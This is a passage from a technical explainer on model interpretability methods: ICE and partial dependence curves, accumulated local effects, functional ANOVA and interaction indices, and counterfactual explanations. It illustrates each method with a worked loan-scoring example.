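The first four rows of the table are ICE curves, and the partial dependence curve is their average. ICE curves need no extra model runs, because the analyst has already computed every point to get that average.

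Goldstein and colleagues showed how much the average can hide with 1,000 simulated cases from the formula

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket equals 1 if X₃ is at least 0 and equals 0 otherwise. X₂ has a slope of −5 for about half of the cases and +5 for the rest. The partial dependence curve of a model trained on these data was almost flat, as if X₂ hardly mattered, while the ICE plot showed one group of lines rising and another falling.

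The loan model would behave the same way if its income term were −20I instead of +20I. A high income would then lower the score by 20 points for applicants with a short history and raise it by 20 for those with a long one. The partial dependence curve would be flat at 15, yet income would have a permutation importance of 200, the same as a missed payment. A flat curve for a feature with high importance is a reason to look at the individual curves. Some flat curves are accurate, though. If the lender plots the approval rate instead of the score, the curve for a missed payment stays at one quarter because a missed payment changes nobody's decision.

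ICE curves often start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues therefore drew a centred version, which subtracts each curve's value at a chosen point (usually the lowest value of the feature), and a version that plots each curve's slope. In a random forest trained on the Boston housing data, the partial dependence of price on the age of the homes was nearly flat. The centred curves showed predicted prices rising with age in some areas and falling in others, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. When the researchers coloured the curves by number of rooms, they found that the rising curves were mostly for areas with larger homes.

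*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends adding ICE curves to a partial dependence plot or drawing separate curves for subgroups.

### Regional effect plots

Colouring the lines only works if the analyst guesses which second feature matters. *REPID* (2022) automates the search. It measures how far the ICE curves are from their average shape, tries splitting the cases on each of the other features, and keeps the split that brings the curves in each group closest together. It then repeats this within each group until further splits no longer help and draws one partial dependence curve for each final group, or region.

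In the loan model, we can centre each applicant's income curve on its own mean. The curves then run from −10 to +10 for a short history, from −30 to +30 for a long one, and from −20 to +20 on average. Every curve is 10 points from the average at both ends, so the mean squared distance is 100. Splitting applicants by missed payments leaves it at 100, because each half still mixes short and long histories. Splitting them by length of history reduces it to 0 and produces two curves, one rising by 20 points and the other by 60, which describe every applicant correctly.

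*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) shows that this mean squared distance, 100 here, is the smallest squared error that any single curve can achieve in a region, so an analyst can report how much a curve leaves out. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) draws bands around regional curves to show this, and extends the method to other types of effect plot. The Python package *Effector* (2024) also reports what share of the model's variance the curves reproduce. For the loan model, the three ordinary curves added together reproduce 88% of the variance in scores.

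The search considers one split at a time, so, like a decision tree, it can miss a pattern that appears only after two. Suppose a high income helped applicants who had exactly one of a long history and a missed payment, but hurt those who had both or neither. No single split would bring the curves closer together, so the search could stop before making any.

### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence also runs the model on invented cases, and if features are strongly correlated, some of these may be unlike anything in the training data. An analyst could instead average the predictions for people who actually have each value. But if high earners tend to have long histories, the apparent effect of income will then include part of the effect of history, as Friedman pointed out.

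Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which avoid both problems by changing each case only slightly:

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[ ∂F/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z ] dz − constant

The integral runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x. At each value z, the formula averages the slope of the model over the cases that really have a value near z, and then adds up these average slopes. In practice, the computation has four steps:

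1. Divide the range of the feature into K intervals with roughly equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case, run the model with the feature at the lower end of its interval and again at the upper end, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and subtract a constant so that the curve has a mean of zero over the data.

This takes 2n runs of the model however many intervals there are. A partial dependence curve with 50 points takes 25 times as many.

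Apley tested both methods on 200 cases in which two features were almost equal and the outcome was X₁ + X₂². For a decision tree trained on these data, the ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola, while the partial dependence curves were far off. Neural networks gave similar results over 50 repetitions. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and trained a well-tuned ensemble of trees on 1,250 cases. For the first feature, the mean squared error was 0.28 for partial dependence and 0.016 for ALE, with each estimate compared with the true curve for its own method.

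The two methods can also have different true curves. In the loan table the features are independent, so both give a rise of 40 for income. But suppose F = x₁x₂, where the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The partial dependence on x₁ is flat at zero, because x₂ averages zero. For ALE, the slope in x₁ is x₂, which averages ρz among cases with x₁ = z, and accumulating these slopes gives the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. (Apley prints twice this value, apparently because of a slip in the integration.) Apley finds it unclear which curve is more meaningful and warns, rightly it seems, against reading either one without looking at the interaction. An ALE curve also combines slopes from different people at different points, so it does not show what would happen to one person moving along the whole range.

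Like partial dependence, ALE is an average that can hide differences between cases, and *RHALE* (2023) adds a measure of the spread around it.

Neither method works well with many similar features. Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, used 46 features to detect rock glaciers (slowly creeping masses of ice-rich debris) in the Chilean Andes. Forty were measures of image texture, many of them closely correlated, and the 46 ALE curves were difficult to summarise in words. Brenning instead drew curves along principal components, which are weighted combinations of features that capture as much of their variation as possible. Three plots then covered 71.6% of the variance in the features, and the model did not need retraining.

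### Causal readings

A partial dependence curve always gives a causal answer about the model, since the analyst changes an input and observes the output. Whether it also describes the world is a separate question. Zhao and Hastie observed that Friedman's formula is the same as one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data, the back-door adjustment:

E[ Y | do(Xⱼ = v) ] = E[ E[ Y | Xⱼ = v, X₋ⱼ ] ]

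Y is the real outcome, the outer average on the right runs over X₋ⱼ, and "do" means that someone sets the feature to v instead of observing it. If F accurately predicts the average outcome, the right-hand side is the partial dependence curve. The right-hand side equals the causal effect if the other features meet the back-door criterion. This requires that feature j affects none of them and that together they block every "back-door" path between j and the outcome, which roughly means that they account for all common causes of the two.

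Suppose the loan score correctly measured ability to repay, and that a pay rise let people clear a missed payment from their file. The missed payment would then be partly an effect of income, which violates the first part. Moving the four low-income applicants to a high income would raise their scores by 50 points on average, 40 directly and 10 through the cleared payments, but the curve shows only the 40. The second part fails if, for example, a secure job raises both income and the chance of repayment but does not appear in the file. In a model trained on real repayments, the effect of income would then include some of the effect of job security.

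*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show what causal researchers call natural direct effects, the effects of changing one feature while the others keep their original values. It also introduces a total dependence plot, in which features that depend on the changed feature change too. This plot requires a causal model of how the features affect each other, which the analyst must assume or learn from data.

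A model's ICE curves can support the opposite conclusion from the raw data. In the Boston data, house prices are higher further from the city's employment centres. In the ICE curves of a random forest, predicted prices fall with distance, although the effect is substantial only very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that buyers pay more to live near work when areas are otherwise alike, but that the disadvantages of central areas, such as more crime, outweigh this in the raw data.

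Zhao and Hastie call the back-door criterion a fairly strong requirement, and they base the causal assumptions in their examples on their own judgement. They leave open whether the drop in prices at high pollution is causal. They recommend using the curves to suggest hypotheses, which experiments or carefully designed observational studies can then test.

### Errors in the curves

Zhao and Hastie also used three learning algorithms to draw curves for the effect of a car's acceleration on its fuel economy. All three curves showed a small effect, but they differed in direction. A curve can differ from the truth because of the model, or because the analyst averaged over a limited number of cases. Heiß and colleagues separate the error into four parts: the systematic bias of the model, the variation between models trained on different samples, and the bias and variance that come from estimating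 the curve.

For partial dependence, the estimation variance at each point equals the variance of the individual curves there, divided by n. If the analyst centres the curves first, only interactions contribute to this variance. In the loan model, a single applicant is therefore enough to estimate the effect of a missed payment exactly. The effect of income is 20 or 60 points depending on the applicant, with a standard deviation of 20, so the estimate from n randomly drawn applicants has a standard error of 20/√n, or 2 points for 100 applicants.

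Practitioners disagree about whether to draw the curves from the training data or from data that the model has not seen. Unseen data avoid a possible bias, but there are usually fewer of them. Heiß and colleagues compared both options with cross-validation, which trains five models, each on four fifths of the data, draws a curve for each from the remaining fifth and averages the five curves. For an ensemble of trees that they deliberately overfitted to 1,250 cases, the total variance of the curve for one interacting feature was:

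| Method | Training data | Held-out fifth | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| ALE | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

Reusing the training data caused negligible bias in their simulations, so they consider it safe, but they suggest cross-validation when a model may be overfitted. Small samples affect ALE more because each interval contains only some of the cases. The simulations covered two types of model and at most seven features, so the advice is less certain for larger problems.

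Other recent work deals with the choice of model. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the partial dependence curves of a Rashomon set, which is the set of all models that perform almost equally well, and resamples the models to draw an uncertainty band. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms with the Rashomon* (2026) treats agreement across such a set as strong evidence that an effect belongs to the underlying phenomenon. This conclusion goes too far, because models trained on the same data would share any bias from a common cause that the data do not record. Agreement does make it unlikely that the effect is a quirk of one model.

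Missing data are a further source of error, because analysts often fill the gaps with estimated values. Earlier work had distinguished uncertainty about the curve of a fixed model from a wider kind that also includes the variation from retraining the model. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) adds the uncertainty from filling in missing data. A correction improves estimates of the wider kind, but it is valid only under strong assumptions that real analyses often violate.

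## Explaining by separating joint effects: feature interactions and functional decomposition

Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, as with income and credit history in the loan model. If they do not interact, the model is the sum of one function that does not depend on the first feature and another that does not depend on the second. In the loan model, a missed payment interacts with neither income nor credit history.

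The interaction between income and history accounts for much of the disagreement between importance measures.

### The functional ANOVA decomposition

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) writes a model as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each group of features:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published this decomposition for independent features in 1948. To find the component for a group S, an analyst fixes the features in S, averages the prediction over the other features, and subtracts the components of all smaller groups within S:

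f_S(x) = E[ F(x_S, X₋S) ] − Σ f_T(x), summed over all T that are strictly smaller parts of S

For income and history in the loan model, the calculation starts from these average scores:

| | Short history | Long history | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| High income | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| Average | 20 | 50 | 35 |

The constant is 35. A high income has a main effect of 55 − 35 = +20 and a low income one of −20. The main effect of history is +15 if it is long and −15 if it is short. The main effect of missed payments is −10 for applicants with one on file and +10 for those without. Applicants with a high income and a long history average 80, but the constant and the two main effects add up to only 70, so the interaction is +10. It is also +10 for applicants with a low income and a short history, and −10 for everyone else. All other interactions are zero. Applicant A,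 who has a high income, a short history and a missed payment, scores 35 + 20 − 15 − 10 − 10 = 20.

The interaction is only 10 points, although the loan formula contains a bonus of 40, because most of the bonus is included in the constant and the main effects. A high income is worth more on average when half of the applicants can collect the bonus. Applicants with neither advantage get an interaction of +10 because the two main effects together subtract too much from their score.

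When the features are independent, the components are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of the score. A component that is equally likely to be +k or −k has a variance of k². In the loan example, income contributes 400, history 225, missed payments 100 and the interaction 100, for a total variance of 825.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced a widely used measure of interaction strength, the H-statistic. It compares the joint partial dependence on two features with the sum of their separate curves, after centring each of them on zero:

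H²ⱼₖ = Σ [ PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ ]² / Σ PD²ⱼₖ

where the sums run over the cases in the data. For income and history, the numerator corresponds to the interaction's variance of 100 and the denominator to 400 + 225 + 100 = 725, so H² is about 0.14. A similar statistic tests whether a feature interacts with any other feature at all, and another one tests for interactions among three features.

H² can be large even when the interaction has little effect on the model's output. If two further features affected the loan score only through an interaction of ±1 point, their H² would be 1, although they would add only 1 to a variance of 825. To find influential interactions, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing the interaction's variance by the variance of the whole model, which gives 100/825, or 0.12, for income and history.

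H² also depends on which output the analyst explains, so a claim that two features interact is incomplete without the scale. For the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), the main effects of income and history and their interaction are all ±1/4, so H² rises to 1/3. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change of scale can also create interactions where there were none. A standard Cox model adds up the effects of a patient's features on the logarithm of the hazard, which is the momentary risk of an event such as death. Converting the result to a hazard or a survival probability turns the sums into products, and the features then interact.

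An interaction in a model may not exist in the world. If two features are highly correlated, a model can represent a curved effect of one of them as an interaction between both, with almost no loss of accuracy. Limited data can also produce apparent interactions by chance. Friedman and Popescu therefore fit a model without interactions, use it to generate artificial outcomes, retrain the full model on those outcomes and recompute the H-statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large H gets when the outcomes contain no interactions.

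Modeling real interactions can greatly improve accuracy. In one simulation with 5,000 cases and 100 features, eight of which affected the outcome, a linear model had a relative error of 0.69. Allowing curved main effects reduced it to 0.61, and allowing interactions reduced it to 0.49.

### Pure, partial and full effects

Many explanation methods turn out to be different summaries of the same decomposition. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, sort them by how much of each interaction they assign to a feature:

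- The pure effect leaves interactions out and consists of the main effect alone.
- The partial effect adds an equal share of each interaction, so a feature gets half of a two-feature interaction and a third of a three-feature one. This is the Shapley value.
- The full effect adds every interaction that involves the feature, without dividing it.

The same three options exist for one prediction and for the variance of all predictions:

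| | Income | History | Missed payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score, pure | +20 | −15 | −10 | −5 |
| A's score, partial | +15 | −20 | −10 | −15 |
| A's score, full | +10 | −25 | −10 | −25 |
| Variance, pure | 400 | 225 | 100 | 725 |
| Variance, partial | 450 | 275 | 100 | 825 |
| Variance, full | 500 | 325 | 100 | 925 |

A's score is 15 points below the mean, and only the partial effects sum to this difference. The pure effects omit the interaction of −10, and the full effects include it twice.

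A centred partial dependence curve shows a feature's pure effect at each of its values. The partial effects on A's score are the SHAP values, and the partial effects on the variance match SAGE's scores for the loan model. Permutation importance uses full effects. It gave 1,000 for income, twice the 500 in the table. This is because shuffling compares the scores for two independent draws of income, and the mean squared difference between those scores is twice their variance. Mean squared SHAP gave 425 because it halves the interaction before squaring it, which leaves a quarter of its variance.

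Dividing the variances by the total variance, 825, turns the pure effects into first-order Sobol' indices (0.48 for income) and the full effects into total Sobol' indices (0.61). Both measures date from the 1990s and were developed for analysing computer simulations. The partial effects become Shapley effects (0.55), which the statistician Art Owen introduced in 2014. Cho and Joseph (2026) note in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that when features are independent, first-order indices sum to at most 1 and total indices to at least 1. Neither set divides the variance exactly among the features unless the model has no interactions.

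Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

where the features are independent with a mean of zero, so each term is one component. When all three features equal 1, the output is 5. The pure effect of x₁ is 1, its partial effect is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, and its full effect is 3. For x₃, which appears in only one interaction, the three effects are 1, 4/3 and 2.

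The choice between pure and full effects can decide whether a feature looks important. In a model of Californian house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. Anyone looking only at the partial dependence curve would have concluded that income hardly mattered. Checking for this problem by comparing the two effects takes little computation, since each needs only two evaluations of the value function.

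The same analysis gave a negative interaction between latitude and longitude, which Fumagalli and colleagues interpret as redundancy. If the features were independent, this value would be a variance and could not be negative. But latitude and longitude are strongly correlated in California because the state runs from north-west to south-east, so the value also includes the covariance between their main effects. It therefore does not measure the strength of an interaction in the model.

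The framework does not cover counterfactuals and covers LIME only in part. The analyst still has to choose how to run the model without a feature, and each choice produces its own decomposition.

### Dividing interactions or reporting them separately

Dividing interactions among features keeps an explanation short, because every feature gets one number and the numbers sum to the prediction. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that this loses a lot of information, because individual Shapley values cannot show whether a model consists of main effects or of complicated interactions. A would get the same values of +15, −20 and −10 from a model with no interactions that added those amounts to 35.

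The alternative is to report interactions as separate items. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, argue that this matters most for tasks that features cannot perform independently, such as recognising that "not" reverses the meaning of "good". The difficulty is that nobody wants to read every interaction, so an analyst sets a maximum size, often pairs, and has to decide what happens to anything larger. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain that Shapley's axioms extend naturally to groups of features but no longer single out one formula. Researchers have therefore proposed several indices:

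- The Shapley interaction index averages the joint effect of a group over the possible sets of other features. The scores for single features are still ordinary Shapley values.
- The Shapley-Taylor index reports the exact components for groups below the maximum size and assigns all larger interactions to groups of the maximum size.
- Faith-Shap chooses the scores that best reproduce the value of every set of features, using an extension of Kernel SHAP's regression.
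- n-Shapley values, from Bordt and von Luxburg, correct the scores for smaller groups so that everything sums to the prediction. They equal Shapley values for n = 1 and the complete decomposition when n is the number of features.

The loan model has no interactions among more than two features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that in such cases n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all recover the true components. For A, these are main effects of +20, −15 and −10, and an interaction of −10. The Shapley interaction index also gives −10 for the pair. But A's ordinary Shapley values already add up to the whole difference of −15, so adding the interaction to them counts it twice.

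The indices disagree when an interaction is larger than the maximum size. Suppose three features together add 1 to the output, while any one or two of them add nothing. An analyst who stops at pairs would report the following scores:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
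| n-Shapley values (n = 2) | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor divides the interaction equally among the pairs it contains, which is a special case of a formula that *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) derives. Shapley-Taylor's scores are right for a single feature but imply that a pair is worth 1/3, when the true value is 0. Faith-Shap's scores imply −1/6 for a single feature and 1/6 for a pair. Both values are wrong, but the total squared error is smaller. The last two rows of the table match only because the example is so small. For a four-feature interaction, Faith-Shap would give each pair 3/10 and n-Shapley values would give 1/3.

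Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley-Taylor with an example of 11 people working on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. A larger group achieves 1 unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair because some pairs cooperate badly. Faith-Shap assigns 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the description. Shapley-Taylor assigns 0 to each person, so it must give each pair +0.1 to reach the team's total of 5.5, which makes cooperation look beneficial. This is a serious fault in a summary of the whole game. But the score of 0 correctly describes what one person achieves alone, so Shapley-Taylor is better for a reader who wants to know what a feature does without the others.

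Some critics accept that interactions should be divided but reject equal shares. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) considers the term x₁x₂² as both features move from 0 to 1. Along a straight line between the two points, integrating the slope in x₁ gives 1/3 and integrating the slope in x₂ gives 2/3, so the paper assigns those shares and calls the equal split a bias. The argument depends on the straight line, because if x₁ changed first, the output would stay at 0 until x₂ changed, and x₂ would get all the credit. For the loan bonus, 40IH, the straight line also gives equal shares.

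### The number of terms

A model with d features has 2ᵈ components, one for each coalition in an exact Shapley calculation. With 20 features, only 190 of the roughly one million components are pairs. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) cites this exponential growth as the reason researchers turned to indices with a maximum size.

Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction among a chosen number of features. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-feature interaction but could not measure it precisely with any reasonable number of samples. Too few samples also produced false effects for smaller groups of features, so an analyst might report interactions between pairs of features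 that do not interact.

Real models vary in how many large interactions they contain. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average size of the interactions in four types of classifier on four datasets. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, relied on very large interactions, yet it was often less accurate than a model with none. Its predictions are also easy to explain by showing those similar cases. A model with many interactions is therefore not necessarily sophisticated, and it may still have a simple explanation.

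### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the components of the classical decomposition overlap and their variances no longer sum to the variance of the model's output. A generalised version, which Charles Stone developed in 1994 and Giles Hooker extended in 2007, requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller group of its features, so the interaction contains only what those smaller groups cannot express. For decades, nobody had an explicit formula for the components of this generalised version.

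Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give an exact decomposition for features with a limited number of categories in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. They build each component from functions whose values are either 0 or ±1 divided by the probability of the feature values, and find the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations.

In the loan model, the size of the interaction depends on how common each combination of features is. Suppose that 40% of applicants have both a high income and a long history, 40% have neither, and 10% have each of the two mismatched combinations. The mean score rises to 41, and the main effects stay at ±20, ±15 and ±10. The interaction becomes +4 for applicants with both features or neither and −16 for those with only one, so it averages zero at every income level and for every length of history. A, a mismatched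 applicant, still scores 41 + 20 − 15 − 16 − 10 = 20. The lender's formula and A's file have not changed, but the interaction in A's explanation has changed from −10 to −16 because A's combination has become less common.

The variances of the components now sum to 789, but the scores have a variance of 1,149. The difference of 360 comes from the covariance between the main effects of income and history, so it belongs to neither feature alone.

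An exact solution for all interactions is practical up to about 10,000 combinations of categories. For larger problems, Ferrere and colleagues use only the combinations that occur in the data. If some combinations never occur, several decompositions can satisfy the condition, and they prefer one with mostly small interactions. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), they extend the formula to continuous features, as long as no region within the range of the data is empty. Their experiments suggest that main effects and pairs often capture most of the variance in a model's output, so the huge number of possible terms is less of a problem in practice.

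*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) estimates the generalised decomposition of an ensemble of decision trees from a data sample, without knowing the feature distribution. Bénard finds that the decomposition behind TreeSHAP is closely related, but its components are noisier and its main effects can contain parts of interactions.

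Correlation also affects how the variance should be divided. If a model uses only X₁, and X₂ has a correlation of ρ with it, X₂ still gets a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. Cho and Joseph build on proportional marginal effects, which for two features divide the variance in proportion to what the model would lose without each one. In their example, y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Although x₃ barely affects y directly, its Shapley effect is 0.20, while its proportional effect is 0.0000005. Their method, PRIME, adapts the proportional rule to noisy data by first selecting the features that matter and then dividing the variance among only those. Whether the lower figure is preferable depends on the purpose, since x₃ would be a good substitute for x₁ if x₁ were unavailable.

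### What a single interaction number leaves out

Even a correct interaction score can be ambiguous, because opposite kinds of logic can produce the same number (Oh, 2026, *How do features act in an individual prediction?*). The loan model approves applicants with a high income *and* a long history, and for A's refusal the interaction between these features is −1/4. If a different lender approved anyone with a high income *or* a long history, the interaction for an applicant with both would also be −1/4. A's short history stops the high income from helping, while the other applicant has two advantages and needs only one.

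Oh therefore compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect in the context of the applicant's other features, and assigns one of six labels: inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated or reversed. A's high income is gated because it adds 20 points alone but only 10 in context. The short history is amplified (−15 alone, −25 in context), and the missed payment is standalone. In a model of medical insurance costs, the same approach showed that smoking had a large effect on its own and that its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

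Across eight real datasets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels, so the labels add information that a single score lacks. They do not require a new theory of interactions, because they were about equally accurate when Oh applied the same rules to Shapley interaction values combined with the effects of the individual features.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, claiming that no single signed score for a pair of features can represent their unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. Their test case has three yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an output of 1 when an odd number of them equal 1. Knowing one or two of the features does not help predict the output, so the only component is a three-feature interaction of ±1/2. They prove that some indices,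 including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give every pair zero, while others, such as the Shapley interaction index, give every pair ±1/4 although no pair interacts.

The zeros are a smaller problem than they seem. When the maximum interaction size is three, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair zero but correctly report the three-feature interaction separately. When the maximum is two, they give each pair ±1/6 and ±1/4 respectively. The example is a good argument against looking only at pairs, but the complete decomposition describes it correctly. Aghilar and colleagues say that their theorem concerns this type of function and is not a general impossibility result.

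Their replacement gives each feature three numbers, based on how much the feature reduces the prediction error when added to each possible set of other features. The unique part is the smallest reduction. The redundant part is the reduction the feature achieves alone minus the smallest, and the synergistic part is the largest reduction minus the one achieved alone. In the test case, every feature gets 0 for the unique and redundant parts and 1/2 for the synergistic part. Like the full decomposition, the method scales poorly, because the number of sets doubles with each additional feature. An analyst who checks only a sample of the sets may miss the smallest reduction and so overestimate the unique part.

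## Explaining by what would have to change: counterfactuals

Feature scores, effect curves and interactions describe how a model turns inputs into outputs. Applicant A, who scored 20, will probably ask only why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. Tim Miller's 2017 review of research in philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that people usually want explanations in this contrastive form. The answer then needs to mention only what made the difference, which for A is the short credit history. With a long one, A would have scored 70 and received the loan.

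Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) turned such answers into a method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that they would have received it with an income of £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, so the applicant doesn't have to understand the model's calculations and the lender doesn't have to disclose them. Wachter et al. hope such explanations will help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change before they apply again.

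A counterfactual of this kind describes how the model behaves, which may not match how the world works. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a model rated Capricorns as more creditworthy than other people. "You would have got the loan if you had been a Capricorn" would then correctly explain the model's decision, even though star signs have nothing to do with repayment.

### Searching for the closest alternative

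Training a model means adjusting its weights while the data stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues reverse this. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the input x′ to minimise

λ × (F(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual data, y′ is the output they want and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and λ sets its size. The search starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, increases λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. It can get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional counterfactuals.

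To see what λ does, suppose that the loan formula also accepted values between 0 and 1. If A's history increases from 0 to h, the score is 20 + 50h, and it reaches the threshold of 50 at h = 0.6. With h itself as the distance, the minimum is at

h = 0.6 − 1/(5000λ)

For λ = 0.001, the search stops at h = 0.4 and a score of 40, because moving further would increase the distance term by more than it would reduce the penalty. For λ = 0.01, it stops at h = 0.58 and a score of 49. Since the real feature can only be 0 or 1, the lender would have to round h up to 1, a long history, which gives a score of 70.

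The choice of distance matters more than the choice of search algorithm. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the median distance of the data from their own median. Dividing by it makes a change cheap if the feature varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, tends to concentrate the change in a few features. With absolute differences, A's solution is a change of 0.6 in history alone. With squared differences, it would be 0.52 in history and 0.21 in the missed payment, which is harder to explain to anybody. The formula does have a flaw with yes-or-no features. If more than half of all applicants share the same value, the median absolute deviation is zero and the distance is undefined.

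Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. Race was coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search with plain squared distance gave it values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They then ran the search with race fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer solution. This removed the meaningless values of race, but one student now needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Grade averages cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a huge change in them added little to the distance. Dividing each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation lowered the grade average the student needed to 2.9.

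In these results, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the network used race. The counterfactuals for white students, from the same network, did not change race. So if a refused applicant's counterfactual doesn't change race, the applicant can't conclude that the model doesn't use it.

### Choosing among valid counterfactuals

Any input that produces the desired decision is a valid counterfactual, and there may be a great many of them. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe three common criteria for choosing:

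- Proximity is the distance between the original input and the changed one.
- Sparsity is the number of features that change, where fewer is better.
- Plausibility is the degree to which the changed input resembles realistic cases.

These criteria can conflict. In one example, a model refuses a 25-year-old with an income of €25,000. It would approve the same person at 35 with an income of €65,000, or at 70 with the same income. Sparsity favours the second option because it changes only one feature, even though the applicant would have to wait 45 years. Many methods also search only part of the space, so a different random seed can produce a different counterfactual. A provider can therefore pick whichever counterfactual is most convenient for it, and outsiders can rarely detect the choice.

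One response is to show several options. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(F(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The first two terms correspond to those of Wachter and colleagues, averaged over the set. The loss differs only in that it stops penalising an option once the output is safely on the right side of the threshold, since an applicant does not need to hit the threshold exactly. The determinant of K rewards variety. With two counterfactuals it equals 1 − K₁₂², which is 0 if they are identical and 3/4 if they are one unit apart. After the search, DiCE improves sparsity by moving features back towards their original values as long as the new decision holds. Users can also fix features that a person cannot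 change, such as age, or restrict features to a range. Researchers call this requirement actionability.

The loan model approves only two combinations, so we can list every option. Applicant A can change the history alone, for a score of 70, or both the history and the missed payment, for a score of 90. Applicant C, who has a low income, a short history and no missed payment, has to change both income and history, for a score of 90. C would also be approved after making these two changes and missing a payment, for a score of 70, which is valid but absurd.

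Showing A both options would not help much, because both require a long history. If A cannot lengthen the history this year, the best score A can reach is 40, even with the missed payment cleared, and the lender still refuses. The counterfactual remains correct, but A can't act on it before the next application. A can still check whether the file is accurate, since the lender may have overlooked an older account, and can ask whether another lender weighs history differently. Because a missed payment never changes this lender's decision, A has a reason not to spend money clearing it for this loan. It would be honest to tell A that no change within A's power leads to approval, instead of offering the next closest counterfactual.

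### Recourse in the world

Recourse is a change that a person can actually make to obtain a better decision. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that even an actionable counterfactual may not provide it. A counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the others constant, whereas an action in the world can have side effects on other features. They therefore replaced the search for a close input with a search for a cheap action:

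minimise cost(a), subject to F(xₐ) ≥ 50

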